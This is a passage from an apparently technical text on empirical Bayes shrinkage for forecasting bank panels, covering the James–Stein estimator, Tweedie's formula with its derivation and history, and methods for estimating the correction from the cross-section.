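Lowering c slightly below 1 reduces the error from noise in proportion to the change, but adds error from bias in proportion to the square of the change, so some shrinkage always helps. The best constant is Σλ_i²/(Σλ_i² + Ns²), which is the linear rule's weight V/(V + s²) with V replaced by the average squared effect.

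The forecaster does not know Σλ_i² and has to estimate the constant from S. The theorem shows that this estimate is good enough once there are three units. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, gives a short proof, which starts from the identity

(λ̃_i − λ_i)² = (λ̂_i − λ̃_i)² − (λ̂_i − λ_i)² + 2(λ̃_i − λ_i)(λ̂_i − λ_i).

After summing over units and taking expectations, the right-hand side contains the covariance of λ̃_i and λ̂_i. For normal noise, integration by parts shows that this covariance equals s² times the expected derivative of λ̃_i with respect to λ̂_i. Working out the derivatives gives a total risk of

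Ns² − (N − 2)²s⁴E[1/S],

which is below Ns² whenever N is at least 3.

In a wide panel, the fixed-effects result is almost the same as the Bayesian one. Efron and Morris give an upper bound on the James–Stein risk that depends only on N, s² and Σλ_i². For any fixed list of 1,000 effects with an average square of 1, and s² = 0.25, the bound is 0.2002 per unit. The oracle in the running example, where the unit effects are random draws with variance 1, has a risk of 0.2000 per unit.

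The formula above shrinks the estimates towards zero. A version that shrinks them towards their average replaces N − 2 with N − 3, computes S from deviations from that average, and needs at least four units.

The theorem became known as Stein's paradox because it holds even when the units are unrelated. One baseball player's good start changes the estimate for another who plays independently of him. A forecaster can combine unrelated quantities, but usually gains little by doing so. If the average squared distance of the effects from the shrinkage point is 100 times the noise variance, the total error falls by only about 1 per cent. The gain is large only when the forecaster can choose a shrinkage point close to most of the units' effects, which is more likely when the units are similar.

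Efron remarks that treating the James–Stein rule as an empirical Bayes method gives up the theorem's guarantee that the rule always has lower expected total squared error than no shrinkage, but gains flexibility. The theorem also assumes that the noise variance is the same for every unit. *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation of Fixed Effects in Linear Panel Data Models* (2023) points out that when the variance differs, the usual empirical Bayes shrinkage may do worse than no shrinkage.

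### Units that shrinkage harms

James and Stein's theorem is only about the total error. In the textbook chapter's simulation, the noise variance is 1, nine of the ten fixed means lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. The James–Stein rule lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary means, but the average squared error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

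The harm can be much larger in a wide panel. Suppose that N − 1 units have an effect of zero and one unit has an effect of θ. With s² = 1 and a large N, S is about N + θ², so the rule moves the exceptional unit's estimate by about Nθ/(N + θ²). This shift is largest when θ = √N, where it equals √N/2 and gives a squared error of N/4. Efron and Morris give the same figure for the worst case. With 1,000 units, the exceptional unit's expected squared error could be about 250 times what it would be without shrinkage. This case requires all the other units to have the same effect and the exceptional unit to be about 32 standard deviations away from them.

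A forecaster can reduce the harm by limiting how far the rule may move any estimate. Efron and Morris call the result a limited-translation estimator. For their 18 baseball players, the full rule could give a single player up to 4.60 times the risk of his unshrunk average. A limit of 0.68 standard deviations reduces that maximum to 1.52 times and keeps 80 per cent of the total savings. A limit of one standard deviation keeps about 90 per cent.

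The limit improved the prediction for Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter who had batted .400 in his first 45 at-bats. The full rule predicted .290 for the rest of the season, the limited rule predicted .351, and he batted .346. The limit worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who had started at .178 and went on to bat .316. The full rule predicted .244 for him and the limited rule only .218. Munson had been unlucky, and the limit reduces shrinkage for unlucky and bad players alike.

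In the running example, limiting the correction to one standard deviation (0.5) loses little of the posterior mean's improvement over the plug-in. When V = 1, the limit affects only estimates more than 2.5 from the mean, about 2.5 per cent of units, and loses less than 1 per cent of the improvement. When V = 0.1, it affects 24 per cent of units and loses about 10 per cent of the improvement.

A common prior also does harm when the units do not come from one population. Giacomini and colleagues allow each unit's effect to have its own variance and calculate the error from assuming a common variance. Suppose most banks come from a population with V = 0.1, but a few specialized banks come from one with V = 1 and the same mean of 0. The common rule multiplies every estimate by about 0.29, although 0.8 would be right for the specialized banks. For a specialized bank with an estimate of 2, the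 forecast is too low by about 1.0. A forecaster who can identify the specialized banks can avoid this by giving them their own prior.

Davis and Hector (2026), in *Heterogeneity-adaptive shrinkage estimation and inference for linear panel models*, try to find such groups from the data and give each group in a panel regression its own shrinkage weight. They prove that some amount of shrinkage lowers the total squared error of the coefficients, whatever point the estimates move towards. That amount is difficult to estimate. The usual method, which chooses the weights that minimize an unbiased estimate of the total error, shrinks too much on average. In simulations with three groups, it did worse than no shrinkage in 9.28 per cent of runs, compared with 2.15 per cent for their corrected criterion.

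With five groups, their method cut the total squared error by 57 per cent when all the groups were identical, by 20 per cent when three were identical and two very different, and not at all when all five differed moderately. Better coefficients lead to better forecasts, but these simulations had 100 or more observations per group. The gains may not carry over to banks with four quarters of data each, where a separate weight for every bank would be hard to estimate.

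### Losses other than squared error

The posterior mean is the best forecast because the loss is squared error. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median of the distribution of Y_i,T+1 given the data. When the unit effects and shocks are normal, the median equals the mean, and Efron and Morris note that the posterior mean is then best for any loss that increases with the size of the error.

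This equivalence requires a loss that treats errors in both directions alike. In a stress test, forecasting too much revenue may be worse than forecasting too little. Suppose each unit of overprediction adds three times as much loss as a unit of underprediction. The best forecast is then the 25th percentile, because the outcome is three times as likely to be above it as below it, which offsets the threefold difference in loss. In the running example with V = 1, the outcome has a standard deviation of √1.2 ≈ 1.10 given the data, so the best forecast is 0.74 below the posterior-mean forecast for every bank.

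The mean may also be the wrong summary for a decision about λ_i itself. In the population where every λ_i is either 1 or −1, a bank with an estimate of 0.1 has a posterior mean of 0.38, a value that no bank has. Someone who must classify this bank should choose 1, which has a probability of 69 per cent.

### The spread and ranking of posterior means

As the example with V = 1 showed, a list of posterior means makes the units look more alike than they are. Under the linear shrinkage rule, the variance of the posterior means is

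[V/(V + s²)]² × (V + s²) = V²/(V + s²),

which is smaller than V by exactly the posterior variance, Vs²/(V + s²). For any prior, the variance of the true effects is the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance, so the posterior means are always less spread out unless there is no uncertainty about the λ_i.

The difference matters most when the data are noisy. When V = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.17 for the posterior means, 0.32 for the true effects and 0.59 for the unit estimates. Suppose a supervisor wants to know how many of the 1,000 banks have an intercept above 0.5. About 57 do, but only one or two posterior means and about 199 unit estimates exceed 0.5. The supervisor can instead estimate the number by adding up the banks' posterior probabilities of exceeding 0.5, which gives 57 on average.

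Another option is to stretch the posterior means until their variance equals V, by multiplying each raw estimate's distance from μ by √(V/(V + s²)). The stretched values are useful for a histogram of the banks because they have the right spread, but they are worse forecasts than the posterior means. When V = 0.1, stretching raises the mean squared error from 0.071 to 0.093, still far below the plug-in's 0.25.

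Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of the units when they all have the same noise variance, because a higher estimate then always gives a higher posterior mean. It can change the ranking when the variances differ. Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, with very different sample sizes. The city with the highest observed rate, 29 per cent above the expected level, also had one of the noisiest estimates, with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced its rate to 3.5 per cent above the expected level and moved the city from first place to twelfth.

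Ranking by posterior mean is sensible for someone who wants the best estimate for each unit, but it may not suit someone looking for extreme cases. Suppose bank A has four quarters of data and an estimate of 1, and bank B has one quarter and an estimate of 1.5. When V = 1, the posterior means are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, so A ranks higher. But the posterior variance is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the probability that λ_i exceeds 1.5 is 6 per cent for A and 14 per cent for B. A supervisor who ranks banks by posterior mean will tend to leave those with short histories out of both the top and the bottom of the list, even though their true effects are as likely to be extreme as any other bank's.

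## Tweedie's formula for the posterior mean

Every posterior mean calculated so far has used a prior that the forecaster knew. In practice a forecaster with a thousand banks has the thousand estimates λ̂_i and no direct view of π. Tweedie's formula obtains the posterior mean from the distribution of those estimates:

E[λ_i | λ̂_i] = λ̂_i + s² × (d/dλ̂_i) ln p(λ̂_i).

Here p is the density of the estimates across units, the smooth curve that their histogram approaches as N grows. The term added to λ̂_i is the Tweedie correction. The slope of ln p is the proportional rate at which the density changes, so a slope of −1.6 means an estimate 0.01 higher is about 1.6 per cent less common.

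The correction is the average noise among units with that estimate, with its sign reversed. It is negative where the density is falling, because more banks reached the estimate through good luck than through bad luck. It is positive where the density is rising and zero at a peak, where the noise averages to zero. The formula holds only if the noise is normal with a known variance s², but it puts no restriction on the shape of π.

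### The derivation

Let x be a possible value of the unit estimate. The density at x is the average, over the population of unit effects, of the density with which a unit with effect λ produces x:

p(x) = ∫ f(x | λ) π(λ) dλ, where f(x | λ) = c × exp{−(x − λ)²/2s²}

and c is a constant. The prior does not contain x, so differentiating p means differentiating f alone. The chain rule gives

(d/dx) f(x | λ) = [(λ − x)/s²] f(x | λ),

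and therefore

p′(x) = (1/s²) ∫ (λ − x) f(x | λ) π(λ) dλ.

Taking the derivative inside the integral is legitimate for any prior, because the slope of a normal density is bounded. Now divide both sides by p(x). By Bayes' rule, f(x | λ)π(λ)/p(x) is the posterior density of λ given x, so the integral becomes a posterior expectation:

p′(x)/p(x) = (1/s²) (E[λ | x] − x).

The left-hand side is the slope of ln p(x). Multiplying by s² and adding x gives the formula.

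In their 2018 working paper, Liu and colleagues derive the formula slightly differently. They start from the fact that the posterior density integrates to one for every x and differentiate that equation. An intermediate line has 1/σ² where T/σ² is correct. With σ² = 1 and T = 4, computing from that line would give 0.4 instead of 1.6 for a bank with an estimate of 2 and a slope of −1.6. Their final formula has the right factor, σ²/T.

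Differentiating the posterior mean once more gives the posterior variance, by the same steps:

Var(λ | x) = s² × (d/dx) E[λ | x].

When π is normal with V = 1, the posterior mean rises by 0.8 for each unit of x, so the posterior variance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, as before. Since a variance cannot be negative, the posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises. Units with equal noise variances therefore keep their ranking under any prior. An estimated density can violate this condition, so the condition also serves as a check on the estimate of the density.

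### Avoiding deconvolution

The middle step of Walters's three-step recipe recovers π, the distribution of true parameters, from the noisy estimates. This step, called deconvolution, is difficult because noise smooths away the detail in π. Suppose the unit effects bunch at intervals of 1, so that π has a ripple with a wavelength of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 makes the ripple about 139 times smaller in p. To recover it, a forecaster has to magnify all variation at that wavelength in the estimated p by the same factor, including variation that is only sampling error.

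Tweedie's formula avoids this step because it requires only the slope of the log of p, the density of the numbers the forecaster can observe. A small ripple of the same wavelength in p changes the posterior mean by at most s² × 2 × 3.14 ≈ 1.6 times the ripple's size relative to p. The features of the prior that are nearly impossible to recover therefore have almost no effect on the forecast.

The posterior mean still depends on the prior π, because π determines p. A supervisor who wants the probability that a bank's λ_i exceeds 0.5 needs more than the slope of ln p at one point, and the usual way to compute that probability is to estimate π.

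### A normal prior and a two-point prior

Take s² = 0.25 and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit estimates are then normal with variance V + s² = 1.25, and

ln p(x) = constant − x²/2.5.

The slope of the log marginal density is −x/1.25. For a bank with an estimate of 2, the slope is −1.6, so the correction is 0.25 × (−1.6) = −0.4 and the posterior mean is 1.6. For a general normal prior, the correction is −[s²/(V + s²)](x − μ), which gives the linear shrinkage rule. If the forecaster knows that μ = 0 but not V, and estimates 1/(V + s²) from the cross-section by (N − 2)/Σ_j λ̂_j², the formula becomes the James–Stein estimator.

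For the population in which half the banks have λ_i = 1 and half have λ_i = −1, p is the average of two normal curves centered at 1 and −1. Expanding the squares in their exponents gives

p(x) = constant × exp{−x²/2s²} × cosh(x/s²),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The derivative of ln cosh is tanh, so the slope of ln p is −x/s² + tanh(x/s²)/s². Multiplying by s² and adding x cancels the first term, and the posterior mean is tanh(x/s²).

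At x = 0.5 the density is rising towards its peak near 1, and its log has a slope of 1.86. The correction is +0.46, which moves the estimate away from the overall mean to the 0.96 found earlier. The linear rule gives 0.40. At x = 1.5 the correction is −0.50, because a bank with that estimate almost certainly has λ_i = 1 and was lucky.

An estimate of exactly 0 gets no correction, although it lies in a dip of the density. The bank is equally likely to be of either kind, so its posterior variance is 1, four times the noise variance. At 0 the posterior mean rises at a rate of 4 per unit of x, so a small error in the estimate has a large effect on the forecast.

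### A skewed population and the L-shaped correction

Real populations are often skewed, with a few units far above the rest, and seldom split into two points. Liu and colleagues use a skewed population in their first simulation, where the λ_i follow a gamma distribution with shape 2. When V = 1, this distribution starts at zero, has a mean of 1.41, and has a long right tail. The corrections for s² = 0.25 are as follows.

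| Unit estimate | Tweedie correction | Correction under the linear rule | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.28 | +0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.28 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.02 | +0.08 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.12 | 1.80 |
| 3 | −0.26 | −0.32 | 2.74 |
| 5 | −0.30 | −0.72 | 4.70 |

The plot of the correction against the estimate falls steeply on the left and then becomes nearly flat, a shape that Liu and colleagues compare to the letter L. No bank has a negative λ_i, so an estimate of −1 must come from bad shocks, and the formula moves it almost to zero.

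The flat part comes from the right tail of the gamma distribution, where the density shrinks by nearly the same proportion with each further step, at a rate that never exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41 per unit. The correction for a high estimate is therefore at most 0.25 × 1.41 = 0.35. Under a normal prior, the correction keeps growing with the estimate, because a normal density shrinks by a larger proportion with each step away from its center. The linear rule would therefore attribute too much of the distance from the mean to luck for the roughly eight banks in a thousand with estimates above 5. A bank at 5 should be forecast with an intercept of 4.70, not the linear rule's 4.28.

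Getting the shape right gives a moderate gain when averaged over all units. Under any prior with V = 1, the linear rule has a compound risk of 1,200 for a thousand units, compared with 1,177 for the oracle in this simulation. A version of the predictor that fitted a single normal density to the estimates, and so used the linear rule, had a relative regret of 0.13 over all units and 0.53 among the 5 per cent with the highest latest outcomes.

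If all the banks have the same intercept μ, the estimates differ only through noise. Their density is normal with variance s², the correction is −(x − μ), and every bank's posterior mean is μ. So the formula also covers the case where pooling is exactly right.

The plug-in predictor's excess risk per unit over the posterior mean is the average squared correction, which is s⁴ times the average squared slope of ln p. This average squared slope is the Fisher information of p, which is smallest for the normal among all densities with the same variance. For a given V, the posterior mean therefore improves least on the plug-in when the prior is normal. With V = 1, it reduces risk by 0.05 per unit for the normal prior, about 0.07 for the gamma and 0.18 for the two-point prior.

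### Conditioning on the first observation

In a dynamic panel, a bank's starting value Y_i0 may carry information about λ_i. The derivation still works if π(λ | Y_i0) replaces π(λ) in every line and Y_i0 stays fixed while x varies. The result in the 2018 working paper is

E[λ_i | Y_i0, …, Y_iT] = λ̂_i + (σ²/T) × (∂/∂λ̂_i) ln p(λ̂_i, Y_i0).

The density in the formula is the joint density of the estimate λ̂_i and the starting value Y_i0. The conditional density of λ̂_i given Y_i0 gives the same result, because the two log densities differ only by ln p(Y_i0), whose derivative with respect to λ̂_i is zero.

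How much the starting value matters depends on the history before the sample. Suppose each bank had been running for a long time before period 0 with a constant λ_i and ρ = 0.8, as in the joint normal distribution from which Liu and colleagues build their second simulation. If σ² = 1, its starting value has mean 5λ_i and variance 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78. Dividing Y_i0 by 5 then gives an unbiased estimate of λ_i with variance 0.11, so the starting value is as informative about λ_i as nine quarters of data. If the unit effects have mean 0 and variance 1 across all banks, they have mean 0.18Y_i0 and variance 0.1 among banks with the same starting value.

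For a bank with an estimate of 2, the posterior mean is 1.6 if the forecaster ignores the bank's starting value. If the forecaster uses it, the posterior mean is 0.57 for a bank that started at 0, 1.21 for one that started at 5, and 1.86 for one that started at 10. Using the starting value lowers the average risk per unit from 1.20 to 1.07. These gains depend on a stable past. If a bank had just merged, its starting value would be less informative about its current λ_i. The drawback of conditioning on the starting value is that the forecaster has to estimate a density in two dimensions instead of one.

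The same posterior mean serves for forecasts further ahead. Substituting the model into itself h times gives

Ŷ_i,T+h = (1 + ρ + … + ρ^(h−1)) × E[λ_i | Y_i0, …, Y_iT] + ρ^h Y_iT.

With ρ = 0.8 and h = 4, the multiplier on the unit effect is 2.95, so a correction of −0.4 lowers the year-ahead forecast by 1.18. The plug-in's estimation error adds 25 per cent to the variance of the shocks one quarter ahead and 94 per cent to the variance of the shocks accumulated over four quarters. The posterior mean's error adds 75 per cent over four quarters when V = 1 and the starting values are uninformative.

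### Several coefficients per unit

When units differ in several coefficients, λ̂_i is a vector, the slope becomes a vector of partial derivatives, and a matrix takes the place of s². Let w be the matrix whose rows are the regressors with unit-specific coefficients in each of the T periods. Let Σ be the diagonal matrix of shock variances, which may differ from period to period. The unit estimate is a weighted regression on bank i's own data, and its noise has the covariance matrix

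C = (w′Σ⁻¹w)⁻¹.

The general formula of Liu and colleagues is then

E[λ_i | data] = λ̂_i + C × ∂ ln p(λ̂_i, H_i)/∂λ̂_i,

where H_i collects the starting values and any outside regressors that differ between banks. In the model with only an intercept, C is σ²/T and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The off-diagonal elements of C matter. In the earlier unemployment example, the errors in a bank's estimated level at 5.5 per cent unemployment and in its estimated slope are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.25 and 0.2. Suppose the true levels and slopes are normal across banks with mean 0 and the same variances as before, 1 and 0.1. A bank with an estimated level of 2 and an estimated slope of 0.9 then has posterior means of 1.6 and 0.3. At 8 per cent unemployment, replacing the estimates with the posterior means lowers the part of the bank's forecast that depends on these coefficients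 from 4.25 to 2.35.

Most regression software reports the intercept at zero unemployment instead, here 2 − 5.5 × 0.9 = −2.95. In these terms the noise in the intercept has variance 6.3, and its covariance with the noise in the slope is −1.1. The log density has a partial derivative of −1.6 with respect to the intercept and −11.8 with respect to the slope. The matrix formula gives an intercept correction of

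6.3 × (−1.6) + (−1.1) × (−11.8) = +2.9,

so the posterior mean is −0.05, which agrees with 1.6 − 5.5 × 0.3. A forecaster who multiplied each derivative only by that coefficient's own variance would move the intercept by −10.1, in the wrong direction.

The formula holds for any number of coefficients, but the density becomes harder to estimate with each added coefficient. A bank model with an intercept, three macroeconomic responses and a starting value requires estimating a five-dimensional density.

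### From Eddington to Robbins

In 1913, Arthur Eddington considered how errors in measured brightness distort the number of stars that astronomers record in each brightness class. Faint stars are far more common than bright ones, so errors push more faint stars up into a class than bright stars down into it. The Tweedie correction is negative where the density falls for the same reason. Eddington returned to correcting statistics for accidental error in a 1940 paper.

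Maurice Tweedie (1919–1996) was a British medical physicist and statistician who worked at the University of Liverpool. His name reached the formula through Herbert Robbins. In 1956, Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, considered observations whose density has the form e^{λx} f(x) h(λ), so that the parameter and the observation meet only in a product in the exponent. He called such densities Laplacian, cited a 1947 paper by Tweedie on them and thanked him for the example. The posterior mean for all of them is

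E[λ | x] = (d/dx) ln[p(x)/f(x)].

For normal noise with variance 1, f(x) is proportional to exp{−x²/2}, so the slope of −ln f(x) is x and the expression becomes x plus the slope of ln p(x).

Statisticians now call these densities exponential families. The term "Tweedie distributions" refers instead to distributions whose variance is proportional to a power of the mean. A "Tweedie" option in statistical software nearly always means these distributions, which have no special role in the posterior-mean formula.

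Robbins also gave a version for counts. If each unit's count follows a Poisson distribution with its own rate, the posterior mean of the rate for a unit with count x is

(x + 1) × p(x + 1)/p(x),

where p(x) is the share of units with that count. Suppose 300 of a bank's branches had one case of fraud last year and 90 had two. The estimated rate for a branch with one case is 2 × 90/300 = 0.6 a year. The gain can be large when the rates are similar. In one of Robbins's examples, with gamma-distributed rates that have mean 10 and variance 1, the Bayes estimate has one eleventh of the mean squared error of the raw count.

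Some noise distributions have no such formula. For the number of successes in r trials, Robbins could estimate only the rule that uses each unit's first r − 1 trials. For the Laplacian case, he suggested replacing p with a smoothed version of the observed frequencies, but he did not investigate whether the resulting average error approaches that of a forecaster who knows the prior. For panels, answering that question required another theorem because the common parameters are also estimated.

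### Efron on selection bias and relevance

The formula attracted wide attention after Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) used it to correct the most extreme of a large number of estimates. García Rasines reproduces the paper's main example in the lecture notes *Selective Inference*. In the example, the effects of 5,000 units follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and each unit has one observation with noise variance 1. The statistician wants to estimate the effects of the 100 units with the highest observations. The log of the exponential density has slope −1, so the correction for a high observation is almost exactly −1.

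Efron then tested the correction with an estimated density, using 100 simulated data sets of 1,000 units and examining the 20 highest and 20 lowest observations in each. For the highest group, the raw errors centered on about +1 and the corrected errors on about zero. The correction therefore removed the bias in this example without knowledge of the prior, although a smooth exponential prior is a favorable case.

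Robbins's expression already covered exponential families, although Liu and colleagues credit Efron with that extension. Efron's treatment adds a more useful view of the result, in which the posterior itself belongs to an exponential family with the observation x as the parameter, as García Rasines shows. Successive derivatives of ln[p(x)/f(x)] therefore give the posterior mean, the variance and the higher cumulants. The first derivative is the sum of −(d/dx) ln f(x), an unbiased estimate of the parameter, and the slope of ln p(x), the Bayes correction.

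Geneticists adopted the method to correct for the winner's curse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with the conditional likelihood approach, which corrects each genetic variant's estimate separately. The empirical Bayes method uses the distribution of effect sizes across the genome.

Using the other units raises the question of which ones to include, which Efron calls "relevance". Suppose specialized banks (V = 1) make up 5 per cent of the mixed panel described earlier, and ordinary banks (V = 0.1) the rest. For a bank with an estimate of 2, the density of all the estimates together gives a posterior mean of 1.22. This is the correct average over all banks with that estimate, 63 per cent of which are specialized. But the posterior mean is 1.60 for a bank known to be specialized and 0.57 for one known to be ordinary. The formula is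 exact in each case, but when the bank's type is known, p has to be the density for that type.

A related problem arises when the data include only some of the estimates. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, analyze 326,060 z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) from the abstracts of medical papers, where authors tend to report their more striking results. They model this selection and use only the absolute values of the scores, because a positive sign need not mean a treatment helped.

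In a bank panel, the estimates of failed banks may be missing. If the data include every bank with λ̂_i above some cutoff and none below it, the cutoff by itself does not change the slope of log p above that point, because it only multiplies p by a constant there. A gradual loss of weak banks does distort the slope. For example, if the chance that a bank stays in the data doubles with each unit of λ̂_i, the slope of log p is too high by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With s² = 0.25, every posterior mean is then too high by 0.17.

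Narrower groups make the density more relevant but leave fewer banks to estimate it from. If 5 per cent of the banks in a panel of 1,000 were specialized, the forecaster would have 50 estimates from which to work out the slope of their density, and very few of those would be near 2.

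## Estimating the Tweedie correction from the cross-section

In practice the forecaster knows neither ρ and σ² nor the density of the unit estimates, and has to estimate them all from the panel. The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate ρ and σ² by a method that the unknown λ_i do not distort.
2. Compute each bank's λ̂_i with ρ̂ in place of ρ, and set ŝ² = σ̂²/T.
3. Estimate the joint density of λ̂_i and the starting value Y_i0 from the N pairs. If the starting values carry no information about the unit effects, the density of λ̂_i alone is enough.
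4. At each bank's own pair, find the slope of the log density in the direction of λ̂_i, multiply it by ŝ², and add the result to λ̂_i.
5. Add ρ̂Y_iT to get the forecast.

The bank in the first worked example has an estimate of 0.5 and a latest value of 1.90. If the fitted density is normal with variance 1.25, the slope of its log at 0.5 is −0.4 and the correction is −0.1. The forecast is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.90 = 1.92, compared with 2.02 for the plug-in. Steps 2, 4 and 5 are arithmetic, so the results depend on how the forecaster carries out steps 1 and 3.

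### Estimating ρ and σ² when T is small

The obvious way to estimate ρ is fixed-effects least squares, which chooses ρ and all the intercepts together to minimise the sum of squared errors. This is the same as subtracting each bank's average over time from Y_it and from Y_i,t-1, then regressing the first on the second. Subtracting the averages removes λ_i, but it also makes the regressor and the error negatively correlated, so ρ̂ is too low. The correlation arises because an early shock feeds into later outcomes and so into the bank's average. After the subtraction, the regressor contains that shock with a minus sign, while the error contains it with a plus sign.

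In the running example, with starting values of variance 1, fixed-effects least squares gives a ρ̂ of about 0.57 when V = 1 and 0.30 when V = 0.1, although the true ρ is 0.8. More banks do not help, because each one adds its own average with the same flaw. Econometricians call this the incidental parameter problem. The number of intercepts grows with N, but the noise in each does not shrink. A wrong ρ̂ also leaves a multiple of the bank's own past outcomes in λ̂_i, so the error in λ̂_i no longer meets two requirements of Tweedie's formula, that it have variance s² and be independent of λ_i.

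The variance has the same problem in a simpler form. Even with the true ρ, the average squared residual around each bank's own mean converges to σ²(T − 1)/T, which is 0.75σ² with four quarters. Every correction would be a quarter too small. Liu and colleagues therefore divide by T − 1:

σ̂² = Σ_i Σ_t (Y_it − ρ̂Y_i,t-1 − λ̂_i)² / [N(T − 1)].

One solution for ρ is to remove λ_i without using any averages that contain past shocks. The instrumental-variable estimator mentioned earlier takes differences and uses the outcome two periods back as the instrument:

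ρ̂ = Σ_i Σ_t Y_i,t-2 (Y_it − Y_i,t-1) / Σ_i Σ_t Y_i,t-2 (Y_i,t-1 − Y_i,t-2).

The generalised method of moments (GMM) uses more of the data. In Arellano and Bover's 1995 version, the forecaster subtracts from each observation the average of only the later observations. This cancels λ_i and leaves an error made up of current and future shocks, which are unrelated to earlier outcomes, so every earlier outcome is a valid instrument. With four quarters, these instruments give six conditions for one unknown, ρ, and GMM chooses the ρ that comes closest to satisfying them all.

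Quasi-maximum likelihood keeps the λ_i in the model but replaces them with a distribution. The forecaster pretends that λ_i is normal with mean φ₀ + φ₁Y_i0 and variance Ω, and averages the likelihood over this distribution. Only five parameters remain, however many banks there are. Apart from a constant, bank i contributes

−½ { (T − 1) ln σ² + W_i/σ² + ln(Ω + s²) + (λ̂_i − φ₀ − φ₁Y_i0)²/(Ω + s²) }

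to the log likelihood, where W_i is the sum of squared residuals around the bank's own mean and both W_i and λ̂_i depend on ρ. Fixed-effects least squares minimises the sum of the W_i and ignores the last term. In the running example, at the true parameters, the W_i term has an expected slope in ρ of −1.31 per bank, which is the downward bias. The last term has an expected slope of exactly +1.31, so the two cancel and the likelihood peaks in the right place. These expectations involve only variances and covariances, which is why the method works even if the λ_i are not normal. Liu and colleagues prove its consistency for their simulations, in which the true distributions are skewed or have two peaks.

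The forecaster uses the normal distribution in this step only to estimate ρ and σ², and can still use a more flexible density in step 3. Koenker and Gu instead estimate the distribution of the unit effects for each candidate ρ without assuming a shape, then choose the ρ with the highest likelihood.

### A normal density

The simplest choice for step 3 is to reuse the normal distribution from the quasi-likelihood. The estimates λ̂_i are then normal around φ₀ + φ₁Y_i0 with variance Ω + s², and the correction is

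−[s²/(Ω + s²)] (λ̂_i − φ₀ − φ₁Y_i0).

This is the linear shrinkage rule with a separate centre for each starting value, and it requires no tuning. It is closely related to the best linear unbiased predictor, which Arthur Goldberger derived in 1962 and which has the smallest expected squared error among forecasts that are linear in the data and unbiased. That predictor's estimate of a unit effect equals the posterior mean under a normal prior. Liu and colleagues note that forecasters using this method in panels have assumed that the unit effects are unrelated to the starting values, which means φ₁ = 0.

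The normal correction has only a few parameters to estimate, so it has little sampling error. But it is a straight line whatever the shape of the population distribution. In the skewed population described earlier, it shrinks the highest estimates too much, and a larger panel does not reduce this error.

### A kernel density

A kernel estimate makes no assumption about shape. It places a small normal curve of standard deviation B, the bandwidth, on each estimate and averages the curves. Liu and colleagues leave out the bank in question, so that for bank i

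p̂(x) = [1/(N − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} (1/B) φ((λ̂_j − x)/B),

where φ is the standard normal density. Differentiating each curve multiplies it by (λ̂_j − x)/B². Dividing the result by p̂ gives the slope of the log density at bank i's own estimate:

(m_i − λ̂_i)/B², where m_i = Σ_j w_j λ̂_j / Σ_j w_j and w_j = φ((λ̂_j − λ̂_i)/B).

m_i is a weighted average of the neighbours' estimates, with closer neighbours weighted more. If more neighbours have estimates below the bank's than above it, the density is falling there and the correction is negative. When the starting value matters, the weight w_j is also multiplied by φ((Y_j0 − Y_i0)/B), so a neighbour gets a large weight only if both its estimate and its starting value are close to the bank's.

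The kernel makes the density too wide. On average, p̂ is the density the estimates would have if normal noise of variance B² were added to them, so Liu and colleagues multiply the slope by s² + B² instead of s². If all the banks are identical, with s² = 0.25 and B = 0.2, the blurred density has variance 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Multiplying its slope by 0.25 would remove only 86 per cent of each bank's luck, while multiplying by 0.29 removes all of it.

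The adjustment can make the correction worse, because when the banks differ it treats their estimates as noisier than they are. For a normal population, the average adjusted correction is closer to the right one than the average unadjusted correction when V is below s², and farther from it when V is above s². With V = 1 and B = 0.3, a bank with an estimate of 2 has a posterior mean of about 1.49 with the adjustment and 1.63 without it, and the right value is 1.60. The difference between the two corrections disappears as the bandwidth shrinks.

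But a smaller bandwidth increases the sampling error. With B = 0.3, the formula multiplies the distance between the bank and its neighbours' average, and any error in that average, by (0.25 + 0.09)/0.09 = 3.8. With B = 0.1, the multiplier is 26.

Liu and colleagues start from Silverman's rule of thumb. For 1,000 units it gives a bandwidth of 0.27 standard deviations for a density in one dimension and 0.32 in two. They also impose a floor of roughly 1/ln N, which their theory requires but has no effect in one dimension until N reaches about 400,000. Then they multiply the bandwidth by a constant b chosen from the data. The rule of thumb is designed to estimate the density itself, but the forecast depends on the density's slope, which is harder to estimate and usually calls for more smoothing. In their simulation with skewed unit effects, the best b was about 1.5. In another simulation, where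 the density of (λ̂_i, Y_i0) had two narrow ridges in the shape of a pair of scissors, it was about 0.5, because a wide kernel blurred the ridges together.

### A mixture of normal densities

A finite mixture lies between the normal and the kernel. It describes the density as a weighted sum of K normal curves with weights ω_k, means μ_k and variances v_k. The correction at x is

−s² Σ_k r_k(x) (x − μ_k)/v_k,

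where r_k(x) is the probability that an estimate of x came from component k. Each component has its own linear correction, and the mixture averages them according to how plausible each component is for that bank. In the population where every λ_i is 1 or −1, two components with variance 0.25 and means 1 and −1 reproduce the right correction exactly.

The usual way to fit a mixture is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess and calculates the probability that each bank's estimate came from each component. It then recomputes every component's weight, mean and variance, weighting the banks by these probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the likelihood stops rising. If the mixture also includes each bank's starting value, the means become vectors and the variances become matrices.

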